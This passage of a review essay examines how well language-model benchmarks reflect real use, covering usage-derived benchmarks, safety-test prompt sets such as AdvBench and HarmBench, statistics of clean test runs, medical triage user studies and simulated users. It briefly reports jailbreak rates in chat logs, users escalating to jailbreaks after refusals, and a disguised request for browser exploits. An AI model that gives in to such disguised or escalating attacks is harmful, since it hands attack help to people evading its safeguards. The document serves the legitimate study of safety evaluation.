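It is also possible to start from what people ask and build the tests from that. Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, gathered about 4.5 million public conversations, mostly from WildChat and from sites where volunteers try out and compare chatbots. They wanted a benchmark for each of O*NET's 2,087 detailed work activities, such as "write computer programming code". Checking every conversation against every activity would have meant over nine billion comparisons, so they narrowed the search in stages:

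1. A quick search by embedding similarity picked the 200 activities most likely to have enough conversations.
2. For each O*NET task that belongs to one of those activities, a deeper search retrieved the 300 most similar conversations.
3. Cheap language models threw out poor matches and a more expensive one checked the rest, in six rounds.
4. A model removed homework, jokes and requests that a text-only chatbot could not answer.
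5. From each remaining conversation, a model chose the user message that best fitted the activity.

The researchers made a benchmark from each of the 143 activities that had at least 50 queries. They checked 50 of the matches by hand and found that 91% were right. They estimate that an exhaustive search would have found enough queries for 806 activities, at about 300 times the cost.

These 143 benchmarks cover 6.9% of the activities on the list. When activities are weighted by how often people use Claude for them, the benchmarks cover 31.3% of the usage linked to an activity in Anthropic's published data, or 27.4% of all usage. Weighted coverage is the relevant measure for forecasting failures.

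It still leaves out more than two thirds of the classifiable usage, including Claude's two most frequent activities, improving software performance and tutoring students. In the weighted sum, the omitted activities have *q* above zero and *p* equal to zero, so reweighting can't recover them. Wan and colleagues point out that the set contains similar activities, such as writing code and developing teaching materials. Using the failure rate on a similar activity may be reasonable, but it requires assuming that the two rates are close.

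### Six common uses

Miller and Tang (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Metrics Through Real-World Capabilities*, used much broader categories. They started from a survey of over 18,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations, took the work tasks its designers had rated most suitable for ChatGPT, and sorted them by hand into six uses. They checked these uses against the 100 O*NET tasks that appear most often in Anthropic's data and make up just over half of the recorded Claude prompts. Every task fitted at least one of the six uses.

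For each use, they looked for a benchmark with realistic prompts, sound scoring and a wide enough range of content. This is what they found as of May 2025:

| Use | Share of the frequent Claude tasks, weighted by usage | Best available benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Technical assistance | 65.1% | WebDev Arena |
| Reviewing work | 58.9% | None |
| Generating text and ideas | 25.5% | Creative-writing section of Chatbot Arena |
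| Retrieving information | 16.6% | SimpleQA |
| Summarising | 16.6% | MRCR |
| Structuring data | 4.0% | None |

The shares add up to more than 100% because one task can involve several uses. The benchmarks that AI companies reported covered only technical assistance, information retrieval and summarising. Miller and Tang had to search more widely to find a benchmark for generation.

The lack of a benchmark for reviewing work leaves a gap smaller than the full 58.9%, because part of that share is software work. Miller and Tang include modifying existing programs to correct errors under this heading, and SWE-bench tests that. No benchmark tested the rest, such as proofreading a report or commenting on the tone of an email. Their finding that reviewing work had no benchmark also rests on two people's reading of the benchmarks' documentation, and someone with looser criteria might have found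 a suitable test.

A test may cover the right subject but use different kinds of questions from those people ask. *LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change* (2026) compared climate benchmarks with users' real questions. The benchmarks emphasised science and looking up facts, while users more often wanted knowledge they could apply, along with structured explanations. Total variation distance between topics would not reflect this difference, because both sets of questions fall under "climate".

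### Employment, current use and desired use

The studies above disagree about how badly benchmarks fit, mainly because they compare benchmarks with different things: employment, current use, or desired use. Employment is the share of people who do each kind of work. Current use is the share of today's requests that involve each kind of work, and desired use is what that share would be if models were good enough at everything and nothing else kept people from using them.

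How closely benchmarks match real tasks depends on whether they are compared with jobs or with the use of a particular model. Wan and colleagues cite the study by Wang and colleagues as showing that 39.7% of benchmarking effort goes to mathematics and coding, compared with 3.5% of US jobs. Wang and colleagues themselves give 7.6% of jobs for computer and mathematical work, and neither paper explains the difference. On either figure, the benchmarks give this work at least five times its share of employment. The same benchmarks are fairly close to current use of Claude, since programming made up 33% of conversations in Anthropic's first index, but far from current use of ChatGPT, where it made up 4.2% of messages. Tasks, jobs and conversations are different units, so only large differences like these mean much.

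The picture of current use depends on whether one counts people or requests. Miller and Tang cite a survey in which 88% of employees who used AI at work had non-technical jobs, yet technical assistance accounted for nearly two thirds of the most frequent Claude prompts. They suspect that developers exchange many messages with a model while other workers ask less often, though they note that this needs separate study. Such a difference could explain the gap. If 12 developers each sent 50 messages and 88 other workers each sent five, the developers would send 58% of the messages. More than half of a test set that matched those messages would then reflect the work of 12 people out of 100.

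Nobody seems to have directly measured how people would like to use language models. The closest measure is an estimate by Wan and colleagues of where a chatbot could save time. They had a language model play a worker, break a work task into steps, and estimate how many minutes a chatbot would save on each step. The model predicted time savings of at least 25% on 7,159 tasks. People used Claude little or not at all for 79.4% of these tasks, with the cut-off for each task set at 0.0025% of Claude's work-related traffic.

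These estimates describe potential use, and some workers may not want the help even if it would save them time. They also come from a model's description of a job, not from measurements of people doing it. Still, the gap is so large that current use is probably a poor guide to what people would ask of a better model or one connected to more systems. Apart from the need for physical work, the main obstacles in the simulated interviews were privacy rules and company systems the chatbot could not access. If an employer removed one of these obstacles, the mix of requests could change quickly even if the model stayed the same.

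Tests used to forecast how often a model will fail in the months after release should match current use of the product, with some allowance for growth. Tests of how much of the economy's work a model could do should match employment, and tests used to decide what to build next should match desired use. Wang and colleagues mostly address these last two questions. Their finding that management gets 1.4% of examples is a good reason to write more management tests, but it has little bearing on the accuracy of a failure forecast for Claude, because management tasks made up only 4% of sessions in the survey that Anthropic linked to its usage data.

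### When a different mix changes the results

A mismatch in topics between a test and real use changes a model's overall failure rate only if the model fails more often on some topics than on others. It can change the ranking of two models only if each fails less often than the other on some topic. Suppose model A fails on 2% of coding requests and 6% of others, while model B fails on 4% of both. If coding makes up 70% of the test, A fails on 3.2% of test requests and B on 4%, so A ranks higher. If coding makes up 10% of real use, A fails on 5.6% of requests and B still fails on 4%, so B is the better choice. If A had the lower failure rate on both types of request, it would rank higher under any mix.

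Real models have different strengths to some extent. In *The Capability Frontier*, Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026) studied 21 models on 16 benchmarks and found that different models get different questions right. In their simulations, an ideal system that sends every question to the model best able to answer it had a larger advantage when the mix of topics was more varied.

Wan and colleagues come closest to measuring how changing the mix of tasks affects rankings. They ran ten models on their 143 work benchmarks and on 500 queries drawn at random from the public conversations, and a language model judged each answer against one from OpenAI's o3-mini. The general trends were similar, but OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b tied for first on the random queries and came first by a clear margin on the work benchmarks. A single model had a statistically significant lead on 37 of the 143 benchmarks, and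 gpt-oss-120b was that model on 35 of them.

The clear margin could be partly due to sample size, since the work benchmarks contain at least 7,150 queries and the random set only 500. But the differences between models were also larger on the work benchmarks, which sample size wouldn't explain. So sorting the queries by type of work widened the gap between models without changing the winner. Both sets of queries came from the same public chats, however, so the comparison doesn't test whether a conventional benchmark would have picked the same winner. It also measures only preferences between answers, not how often models fail.

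Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, trained small models on WildChat prompts from one period, region or group of users and tested them on prompts from another. GPT-4o compared each model's answers with those of the same base model trained on prompts from the target group, and judged which were better. The models with mismatched training lost 73% of these comparisons on average, which they report as a 73% average loss.

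The 73% is the share of comparisons lost, not a fall in accuracy. Two equally good models would each lose about half of their comparisons (fewer with ties), and the share lost doesn't measure how bad the losing answers were. The mismatch was also between training and use, not between a benchmark and use. The experiment is good evidence that people's prompts differ enough between groups to matter when training a small model, but it doesn't show that a benchmark with the wrong mix of prompts wrongly predicts how well a model will do in use.

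Other studies mostly assume this effect. Hudson regroups benchmarks by banking activity because, he writes, a model that leads on a general test may do worse at checking documents for compliance in a bank. This is plausible, and he cites earlier work in which a model adapted to finance beat larger general models on financial language tasks. But he combines published scores and runs no tests on bank work himself. Wang and colleagues, and Miller and Tang, show that benchmark topics differ from the topics people bring, but they don't measure how much worse a model does on the neglected ones. None of these studies compares a failure rate on a benchmark with a failure rate in use.

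### The defence of narrow benchmarks

A benchmark may not need to resemble real use if most test results reflect one general ability, because a model that is better at coding will then usually be better at drafting contracts too. Coding is also easier to test because software can check the answers. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a model that can write software can use it to do many other kinds of work. They argue that general programming tests still miss what is specific to each field, but they don't test how far programming skill carries over to other fields.

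Some of Wan and colleagues' results support the defence. Models ranked in much the same order on most of the 143 activities. Other activities had too few public queries to test this way, so the researchers had GPT-5-mini write requests as if it were a worker. Using only these artificial requests, they compared 20 of the original 143 activities with 20 others. The rankings had an average Spearman correlation of 0.86, where 1 means an identical order, so moving to activities with few public queries changed the order only slightly.

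On the 20 activities that had both kinds of request, the rankings from artificial and real requests correlated at only 0.67, so the source of the requests seems to have mattered more than the type of work. With 50 queries per benchmark, some of the difference between this and the 0.86 may be noise, and the 0.86 may be too high because one model wrote all the requests on both sides. But if the difference is real, a developer who matches topics carefully but uses artificial prompts may be fixing the smaller problem.

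Tests matched to an occupation also seem to provide information that general tests don't. Wan and colleagues built artificial benchmarks for 43 of GDPval's occupations, and these predicted the models' GDPval scores with an average correlation of 0.67. In most comparisons they predicted the scores at least as well as general capability benchmarks did, although not all results were statistically significant.

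The defence works better for rankings than for failure rates. The ten models that Wan and colleagues tested ranged from small, cheap ones to o3, one of OpenAI's reasoning models, and almost any sensible test will rank a much stronger model above a much weaker one. But developers often have to choose between two close candidates, whose order could depend on the topic. Even if the rankings matched perfectly, they wouldn't show how often a model fails. If every model failed three times as often on questions about tenancy law as on coding, the two rankings would be identical, but a developer who used the coding failure rate to predict errors about tenancies would underestimate them by a factor of three.

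## Safety test prompts compared with ordinary conversations

Safety tests differ from ordinary use by design. AdvBench, the set of 520 adversarial prompts mentioned earlier, and HarmBench, a similar set of 400, consist largely of requests for harmful help that most people never make.

### How far apart the prompts are

Kaur compared the two sets with 9,089 opening messages drawn at random from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. Kaur used two kinds of similarity score. One relies on embeddings, as Clio does. The other, TF-IDF, compares the words and short phrases in the prompts and gives more weight to those that few prompts contain. A score of 1 means two prompts are practically the same, and a score near 0 means they have almost nothing in common.

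| Average similarity | TF-IDF | Embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Among benchmark prompts | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Between benchmark prompts and real queries | 0.057 | 0.055 |

Benchmark prompts resemble one another more than three times as much as they resemble real queries. A random sample of real queries would show no such difference, so the benchmarks are not a random sample of ordinary chat.

But a test on any single subject would show the same pattern. Five hundred questions about cooking would resemble one another more than they resemble the average query, even if real users had written all of them. Kaur doesn't report how similar the real queries are to one another. If that figure is also about 0.05, the benchmark prompts are no further from a typical query than typical queries are from each other.

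Kaur also measured the distance between whole sets of prompts. The two benchmarks were 0.014 to 0.022 from each other and 0.014 to 0.020 from the real queries. Kaur concludes that the benchmarks, even together, don't establish what prompts a released model will receive, which seems right. But the two sets of harmful requests are about as far from each other as they are from ordinary chat, so these distances can't mainly reflect how hostile a prompt is.

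Similarity scores also don't measure failures. "How do I get into my locked phone?" and "How do I get into my girlfriend's locked phone?" would score as nearly identical, but they call for different answers. Finding out how far a test misstates the failure rate in real use requires measuring failures on both the test prompts and prompts from ordinary conversations.

The paper is a single-author preprint. Its code is public and so are the prompts, so other researchers can repeat the measurements.

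### Whether safety tests should resemble ordinary chat

The main objection to this comparison is that designers of safety tests want their prompts to resemble attacks, so distance from ordinary chat need not be a fault. Kaur concedes this. LMSYS-Chat-1M is a sample of ordinary use, but people also deliberately attack released models, sometimes with prompts that are encoded or disguised as role-play. A benchmark could resemble these attacks even if it is far from ordinary chat.

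The objection seems correct, but then safety prompts have to resemble real attacks instead, and there is some reason to doubt that they do. *Intent Laundering* (2026), an audit of AdvBench and HarmBench, found many blatant phrases in the prompts, such as "commit identity theft". It argues that even unskilled attackers rarely incriminate themselves so openly. This claim is plausible, though it is based on judgement rather than on measurements of attackers' behaviour. A model that has learned to refuse such phrases would do better on the test than against someone who hides their purpose.

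If the prompts did resemble real attacks, testers could use the results in a forecast. As in the weighted sum, they would multiply the failure rate on harmful requests by the share of such requests in use. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, propose this calculation after reviewing 210 safety benchmarks, 79% of which rely mainly or only on pass-fail rates. They illustrate it with refusal rates from a public benchmark and request shares from WildChat. These are the results for Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024:

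| Category | Refused in the test | Share of WildChat queries | Estimated harmful answers per 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 80.6% | 5.93% | 1,150 |
| Violence and extremism | 84.8% | 0.79% | 120 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 7 |
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 1 |

(The paper's main text swaps the refusal rates for the first two categories, so these come from its appendix.)

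The model refused more than 80% of requests in every category, but the estimated frequencies of harmful answers differ by a factor of about a thousand. The estimates are very rough. They are based on the assumptions that every answer other than a refusal is harmful and that the model refuses users' requests as often as it refuses the benchmark's. Yu and colleagues claim only that even crude usage data can change how one reads a safety score.

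A representative sample can also miss the most dangerous requests if they are rare. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) drew 60 harmful prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M to reflect what users ask in a study of refusals. Hate, sexual content and child sexual exploitation accounted for 44 of them, even though the researchers capped each category, and none concerned weapons of mass destruction. Testers therefore have good reason to include a larger share of severe requests than occurs in real use, and they can reweight the results if they also want an overall frequency.

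### What a sample of real attacks would need

According to Kaur, no large public collection of real attack traffic exists, and building one should take priority over enlarging the current benchmarks. This lack of data limited Yu and colleagues when they tried to estimate a chatbot company's copyright liability from HarmBench results. Common jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards) appear in about 1% of WildChat queries (9,845 of 1,039,785). The researchers had no reliable figure for how many of those sought copyrighted material, so they used the whole 1% as a stand-in.

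A useful collection of prompts would need a random sample of traffic and people to check the labels, because automatic filters miss attacks. An early example is *ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023), which examined 10,166 opening prompts from the public demo of Vicuna, an open-source chatbot, and found that 7.10% were toxic and 1.75% were jailbreaks. Most earlier work on detecting toxicity had used social media posts, where people state their views directly, whereas a toxic request to a chatbot may look like a friendly question.

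Existing tools missed most of the toxic prompts. OpenAI's moderation tool caught 11.7%, and Perspective, another widely used tool, caught 2.7% at its recommended threshold. A small model that Lin and colleagues trained on half of their own data caught 68.7% of the toxic prompts in the other half. The same model trained on six older datasets combined caught only 37.2%.

Those tools are more than three years old, so their performance is weak evidence about current filters. But researchers who collect attacks with a filter still get only the attacks it recognises and miss those most likely to succeed. A filter can still save some work. Lin and colleagues used Perspective at a much lower threshold to set aside prompts that were almost certainly harmless, after a trial in which this lost one of 48 toxic examples.

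However, finding jailbreaks by random sampling requires a large sample. If 1.75% of prompts are jailbreaks, a sample needs about 30,000 prompts to include as many jailbreaks as AdvBench has prompts. Rarer attacks would require far larger samples, probably larger than any public dataset.

The collection would also need whole conversations, because people change their approach when a model refuses. *RAW* (2026) looked at what WildChat users did after a refusal. Of the follow-ups it classified, 19.5% were jailbreaks or escalations, compared with 6.5% in similar conversations without a refusal. The number of attacks a model faces therefore depends partly on its own answers, so a stricter model may receive more jailbreaks than the developer's old traffic would suggest. A fixed list of opening prompts can't reproduce this effect.

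Tests that developers build from real traffic are not necessarily representative of it. With GPT-5, OpenAI began replacing its older refusal tests with harder conversations based on production traffic. The *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) explains that OpenAI built this set around cases its existing models handled poorly, so the error rates do not represent average traffic. For GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, OpenAI again reported results on challenging requests, drawn from production and from human red-teaming.

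In one case, OpenAI converts a score on difficult prompts into an estimate for ordinary use. Its bias test checks whether a user's typically male or female name leads a model to give answers with harmful stereotypes. The roughly 600 prompts are deliberately about ten times as difficult as ordinary ones, so OpenAI divides the result by ten. This works only if the factor of ten holds for each new model. It might not, because OpenAI chose prompts to which an older model, GPT-4o-mini, often gave biased answers, and a newer model may give biased answers to different prompts.

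### How much a clean result should change anyone's mind

Even a perfect sample of attacks has to be large enough. The rule of three gives an upper bound on the failure rate after a clean run, but Kaur also asks how much such a run should change someone's beliefs. Suppose a model's failure rate is either high or low. The chance of a clean run on *n* independent prompts at the high rate, divided by the same chance at the low rate, is the likelihood ratio:

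[(1 − high rate)/(1 − low rate)]^*n*

After a clean run, the new odds that the rate is high are the earlier odds multiplied by this ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio near 0 almost rules out the high rate.

A model that fails on 0.1% of prompts is 0.77 times as likely to get through 520 prompts without a failure as one that fails on 0.05%. Someone who had thought the two rates equally likely would, after seeing no failures, put the chance of the higher rate at 44% instead of 50%. The evidence is weak mainly because failures are so rare, rather than because the two rates are close together. Even if the comparison were with a model that never failed, the ratio would be 0.59.

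Common failures are much easier to test for. If the failure rate is either 1% or 0.5%, 138 prompts without a failure halve the odds that it is 1%, and 458 cut those odds by a factor of ten. AdvBench's 520 prompts would cut them by a factor of about 14. The number of prompts needed is inversely proportional to the failure rate, so if the two possible rates are 0.01% and 0.005%, cutting the odds of the higher rate by a factor of ten takes about 46,000 prompts.

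The size of the update a regulator needs depends on how serious a mistake would be. In one of Kaur's examples, a regulator starts with even odds and considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times worse than delaying a safe one. It therefore needs a hundredfold update, which takes 915 prompts at a failure rate of 1% but 92,097 at 0.01%.

Kaur uses these calculations partly to defend benchmarks against the view that they are close to worthless. With 520 prompts and a high failure rate above about 0.13%, a clean run, meaning one with no failures, is stronger evidence than a run with one failure. This is correct, but both results can favor the safer model. At a high rate of 1%, we would expect about five failures in 520 prompts, and at the low rate of 0.5%, between two and three. A single failure is therefore also evidence for the safer model, though weaker than a clean run.

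All of these figures assume the prompts are independent, but test sets often contain near-duplicates. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, reports that 38 of its 200 harmful queries were redundant, which left 162. Clustering can reduce the effective sample size much more, as in the earlier example, where 520 prompts in families of 25 carried about as much information as 150 independent ones. A clean run at the 1% rate would then cut the odds roughly in half instead of by a factor of 14, and a twofold update would take about 470 prompts instead of 138. Kaur warns that using a reduced sample size in the formula is only an approximation, but any positive correlation makes a clean run less informative.

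### Security questions from ordinary users

Attack benchmarks also leave out failures that happen without an attack. In *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild*, Kim, Wu and colleagues (2026) searched 1.7 million English prompts from WildChat and found 14,727 about digital security and privacy. Of the 450 they read closely, a third were requests for general knowledge, such as what phishing is. In others, users wanted help with a banned account or asked whether a shopping app was safe.

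In 31 of the 450 prompts (6.9%), users wanted help with an attack or with getting around a restriction. This percentage is not an estimate of prevalence, because the researchers took 50 prompts from each of nine categories, which ranged in size from 336 to 4,847 prompts. They had already removed conversations flagged as toxic and prompts that began with known jailbreak text.

Some of the harmful requests were hard to tell from legitimate ones. One user told the model to act as a security consultant and list 100 browser exploits "so we can review and fix them". A defender could have written the same message, so refusing every such request would turn away people with good reasons to ask. A benchmark made up of blatantly harmful requests doesn't test whether a model can make this distinction.

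Kim and colleagues then put 270 requests for advice to five models, ten times each. Three of the models scored the answers out of 10 against checklists that the researchers had reviewed. The researchers also checked whether a model's ten answers to the same request agreed with each other.

| Model | Average score | Prompts averaging 7 or more | Prompts answered consistently |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 8.67 | 98% | 97.0% |
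| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8.52 | 94% | 94.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.47 | 91% | 92.2% |
| Qwen 3 | 7.90 | 77% | 89.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 6.71 | 47% | 97.4% |

Factual error was the most common problem in the lowest-scoring answers the researchers read, ahead of help with an attack. Llama 4, for example, took "dox" (to publish someone's private details) to mean the antibiotic doxycycline. Llama 4 also gave the most consistent answers, so consistency does not indicate quality. High-scoring answers could also contradict each other. Claude Opus 4.7 scored at least 9 in two runs when asked whether HTTPS makes a website safe, but it said in one that HTTPS guarantees encryption and confirms the site's domain, and in the other that it guarantees only encryption.

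The graders disagreed more about harmful help than about overall quality. Some real users asked how to get around a ban or a school's website filter. All three graders reviewed the same 10 Llama 4 answers to these requests. GPT-5.5 judged that 5 gave improper help, Gemini 3.1 Pro judged that 3 did, and Claude Opus 4.7 judged that 1 did.

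## The same questions asked by real users

A test can use the same questions that people ask and still give the wrong failure rate. When the questions are identical, so is the mix of question types, so any remaining gap comes from different failure rates within those types. One study measured this gap by having people paste set questions into their own chatbot accounts. Another gave people and models the same medical cases, but the people had to describe the cases to the model themselves.

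### Questions pasted into users' own accounts

Testers usually run a benchmark through the API, one question at a time, and the model has no record of earlier conversations. In a ChatGPT or Gemini account, the service may add stored facts about the user or their past activity to the model's input. *The inadequacy of offline large language model evaluations* (Wang, Ho and Koyejo, 2025) tested whether this personalisation affects the model's answers. The researchers recruited 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users in the United States, who each logged in, pasted 13 prompts into the chatbot and copied the answers into a survey. They also sent the prompts repeatedly through the API to the same models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, both now old.

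Nine prompts each asked for five recommendations, such as restaurants, films or companies. For all nine, the answers varied more across users' accounts than across API runs. When the prompt asked for companies, the models recommended Tesla in 93% of API runs and Patagonia in 91%, but in users' accounts the figures were 35% and 37%.

Users may well prefer more varied recommendations, and the variety isn't a failure. The other four prompts, however, came from benchmarks with correct answers: two medical questions from MMLU, which tests general knowledge, and two questions from ETHICS, which tests moral judgement. On one medical question, the models gave all four answer choices across users' accounts, but not across the API runs. The researchers had picked questions on which the models already gave inconsistent answers, so the difference is probably smaller on a typical question.

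It is also unclear how much of the difference comes from personalisation. A chat app may differ from the API in its system prompt, tools and sampling settings, and the study had no group that used the same apps with memory turned off. Wang and colleagues also added user information to the API runs while keeping everything else the same. They used either a past conversation from WildChat (chosen at random or for its relevance to the question) or a short profile of an invented user. Profiles tended to make the recommendations even more varied than in real accounts, while past conversations had a smaller effect. So user information can produce differences this large, but the study doesn't show that it caused the ones in real accounts.

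The researchers then gave 514 MMLU questions to ten simulated users of each kind. Gemini 2.0 Flash consistently scored lower with a past conversation or a profile added than in any plain API run. The scores varied by about 3.7 percentage points, the gap between the first and fifth models on a public leaderboard, and the researchers conclude that personalisation could completely reorder such a ranking. However, personalisation would change the order only if it affected some models more than others.

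### Medical cases with and without a user

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) is a randomised study from Oxford. It tested what happens when users have to explain the problem and interpret the answer, whereas users in the first study only copied and pasted. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common conditions and agreed on the right level of care for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that each scenario might indicate.

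The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups each used a different language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Each participant handled up to two scenarios, which gave 600 responses per group. For each scenario, they chose a level of care and named the medical conditions behind their choice.

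The researchers also gave the full text of the scenarios directly to the models:

| Model | Named a relevant condition, alone | Chose the right level of care, alone | Named a relevant condition, in conversation with a user |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 64.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 48.8% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 55.5% | 73.2% |

People using these models did much worse than the models alone. In every group that used a model, fewer than 34.5% of answers included a relevant condition and fewer than 44.2% gave the right level of care. The control group gave the right level of care about as often, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. For example, if a third of the answers from people with a model included a relevant condition, about 47% of the control group's answers would.

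Part of the fall from about 95% to under 35% may come from the scoring. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it matched the doctors' list, so answers that named more conditions had more chances to match. Participants named only 1.33 on average. This doesn't affect the scores for level of care, because everyone gave exactly one answer. Those scores fell less, and for Llama 3 the fall was not statistically significant.

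### Where the information was lost

Much of the loss in the table occurred before the model named a condition. On average, the three models named a relevant condition in 95% of cases when they read the whole scenario, but in only 69% when they talked to a user. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16, the user's opening message left out necessary information, and in seven of those the user mentioned more symptoms later. One participant seems to have held back details on purpose to test the model.

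An even larger loss, of at least 34 points, occurred between the models' suggestions and the users' final answers. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. Of the conditions users listed, 38.7% were correct, so users were barely better than chance at picking the right suggestions.

The models also made mistakes of their own. Two users described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words. The model's advice to one was to seek emergency care, and its advice to the other was to lie down in a dark room. A test that uses a single wording for each case would record only one of these answers.

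A model that asks users for missing details might reduce the information lost between user and model. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), 130 people tried such a model and found it more helpful than the standard version it came from. But their opinions don't show whether they made better decisions, and asking more questions would not by itself help users choose among the model's suggestions.

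### What failed to predict the result

Bean and colleagues checked whether two cheaper tests would have predicted the results. One used 236 questions about the conditions in their scenarios from MedQA, a benchmark of medical licensing exam questions. Across the 30 combinations of model and scenario, the model's exam score was largely uncorrelated with its users' results. In several cases a model scored above 80% while its users scored below 20%.

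In the other test, the researchers replaced the participants with GPT-4o and told it to act as a patient without medical knowledge. These simulated patients chose the right level of care 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, both well above the human results. Their results were also far too uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations, either all ten simulated patients got the level of care right or all ten got it wrong.

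Testers could correct for a constant overestimate, but the simulated results only weakly predicted which scenarios would make it hard for people to choose a level of care, and showed no relationship with which ones made it hard to identify conditions. With ten scenarios per model, these estimates are imprecise, so a moderate relationship could have gone undetected.

### Newer models

The Oxford researchers collected their data between August and October 2024, and all three models they tested are now old. Their percentages can't be applied to the models of 2026, which might ask better questions or explain their advice more clearly. The participants were also role-playing. People who are really ill may describe their symptoms more carefully, or less carefully if they are frightened.

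Several later studies tested newer models, but with written cases or set questions rather than users. Kopka, He and Feufel (2026), in *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, gave 45 cases to 22 ChatGPT models and found no overall improvement with newer versions. The best model, o1-mini, was right 74% of the time. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* tested a health product that OpenAI launched in January 2026 and found that it recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies. Its advice in borderline cases also shifted, mostly towards less urgent care, when the case description included family or friends playing down the symptoms.

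In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, GPT-5.5 did best of three models on questions about breathing problems, but all three made major safety errors. These studies suggest that newer models still make mistakes even when given complete information. They can't show whether people now lose less information when they use the models. Testing that would require repeating the Oxford study with current models.

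### Language models in the role of the user

Despite these results, testers often have a language model play the user. In *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026), a framework for testing emergency triage tools, GPT-5.2 ran one of the tools, played its patients and served as a judge of the conversations. Simulated users are cheap and always available, and testers can repeat a conversation as often as they like.

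The most direct test of simulated users comes from customer service. In the benchmark τ-bench, an agent handles requests from airline passengers and online shoppers, who are normally played by a language model. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customers in the same 165 tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the agent throughout. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers.

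Simulated customers were easier to serve than real ones. They tended to give names, email addresses and order numbers at once, whereas a person might write only that they need help with a return. About 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's, and 15% were polite, compared with 49% of GPT-4o's. In a small trial, instructing a simulator to behave more like a person made some habits more realistic but lowered its overall similarity score from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

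*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated shoppers with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The simulations overestimated the agent's success on moderately difficult tasks and underestimated it on hard ones. They were least accurate for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English. Changing the model that simulated the shopper changed the agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points, enough to reverse the ranking of two similar agents.

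*Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, May 2026) compared real and simulated users as whole populations. The researchers took 5,000 coding and 5,000 writing conversations from WildChat and had a language model extract each user's goal. Each of 24 simulators then pursued the same goals in new conversations. Another model described how every user, real or simulated, made requests, gave background and responded to answers. Software sorted these descriptions into 500 clusters, and the researchers compared the share of real users in each cluster with the share of simulated users.

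Their main measure, Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 when the two sets of shares are identical and rises as the sets differ more. For comparison, they measured the divergence between two groups of real users with similar goals.

| Users compared with the real ones | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Other real users | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.246 | 0.466 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.248 | 0.479 |
| UserLM-8b | 0.349 | 0.411 |
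| Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 mixed | 0.226 | 0.459 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and UserLM-8b mixed | 0.251 | 0.401 |

Even the best simulators differed much more from real users than real users differed from each other. When Gemini 3.1 Pro simulated a programmer, it reproduced requests for alternatives and rejections of proposed solutions fairly well. But it rarely wrote the terse orders that real users give, and it added greetings, thanks and enthusiasm that they usually leave out.

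To reduce the gap, Mehri and colleagues mixed pairs of simulators by choosing one at random for each conversation. This helped most when the two had different habits, but the improvement was small, as the table shows. UserLM-8b's lead on writing may be exaggerated, because its developers trained it on WildChat, the source of the real conversations.

Some of the measured gap may come from the assistant rather than the simulated users. The people in WildChat talked to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, while the simulators talked to a much newer model, Qwen3.5. Users may well thank a better assistant more often and correct it less. The change of assistant can't explain the differences between simulators, since they all talked to the same one.

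A simulator that works well in one setting may also do poorly in another. HumanLM-opinion, a small model trained to imitate people, came within 0.001 of the best score on coding in this study. But in the customer-service study by Zhou and colleagues, it scored 46.9 out of 100 for similarity to real customers, while the best simulator scored 76.0. Testers therefore need to check a simulator against people for each kind of task.

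### The cost of testing with people

User studies can be out of date by the time they are published. The Oxford study came out in February 2026, almost 16 months after the last participant finished, though collecting the data took less than eight weeks. A developer that studies its own unreleased model doesn't have to wait for a journal, but eight weeks is still a long time to delay a release.

Paying participants £2.25 each came to only about £2,900, not counting the doctors, the researchers' time or the recruitment platform's fees. Costs rise quickly when a test has many questions. Wang and colleagues stopped at 13 prompts because participants dropped out of longer surveys. At 13 per person, collecting 400 answers to each of the 514 MMLU questions would take nearly 16,000 people per model.

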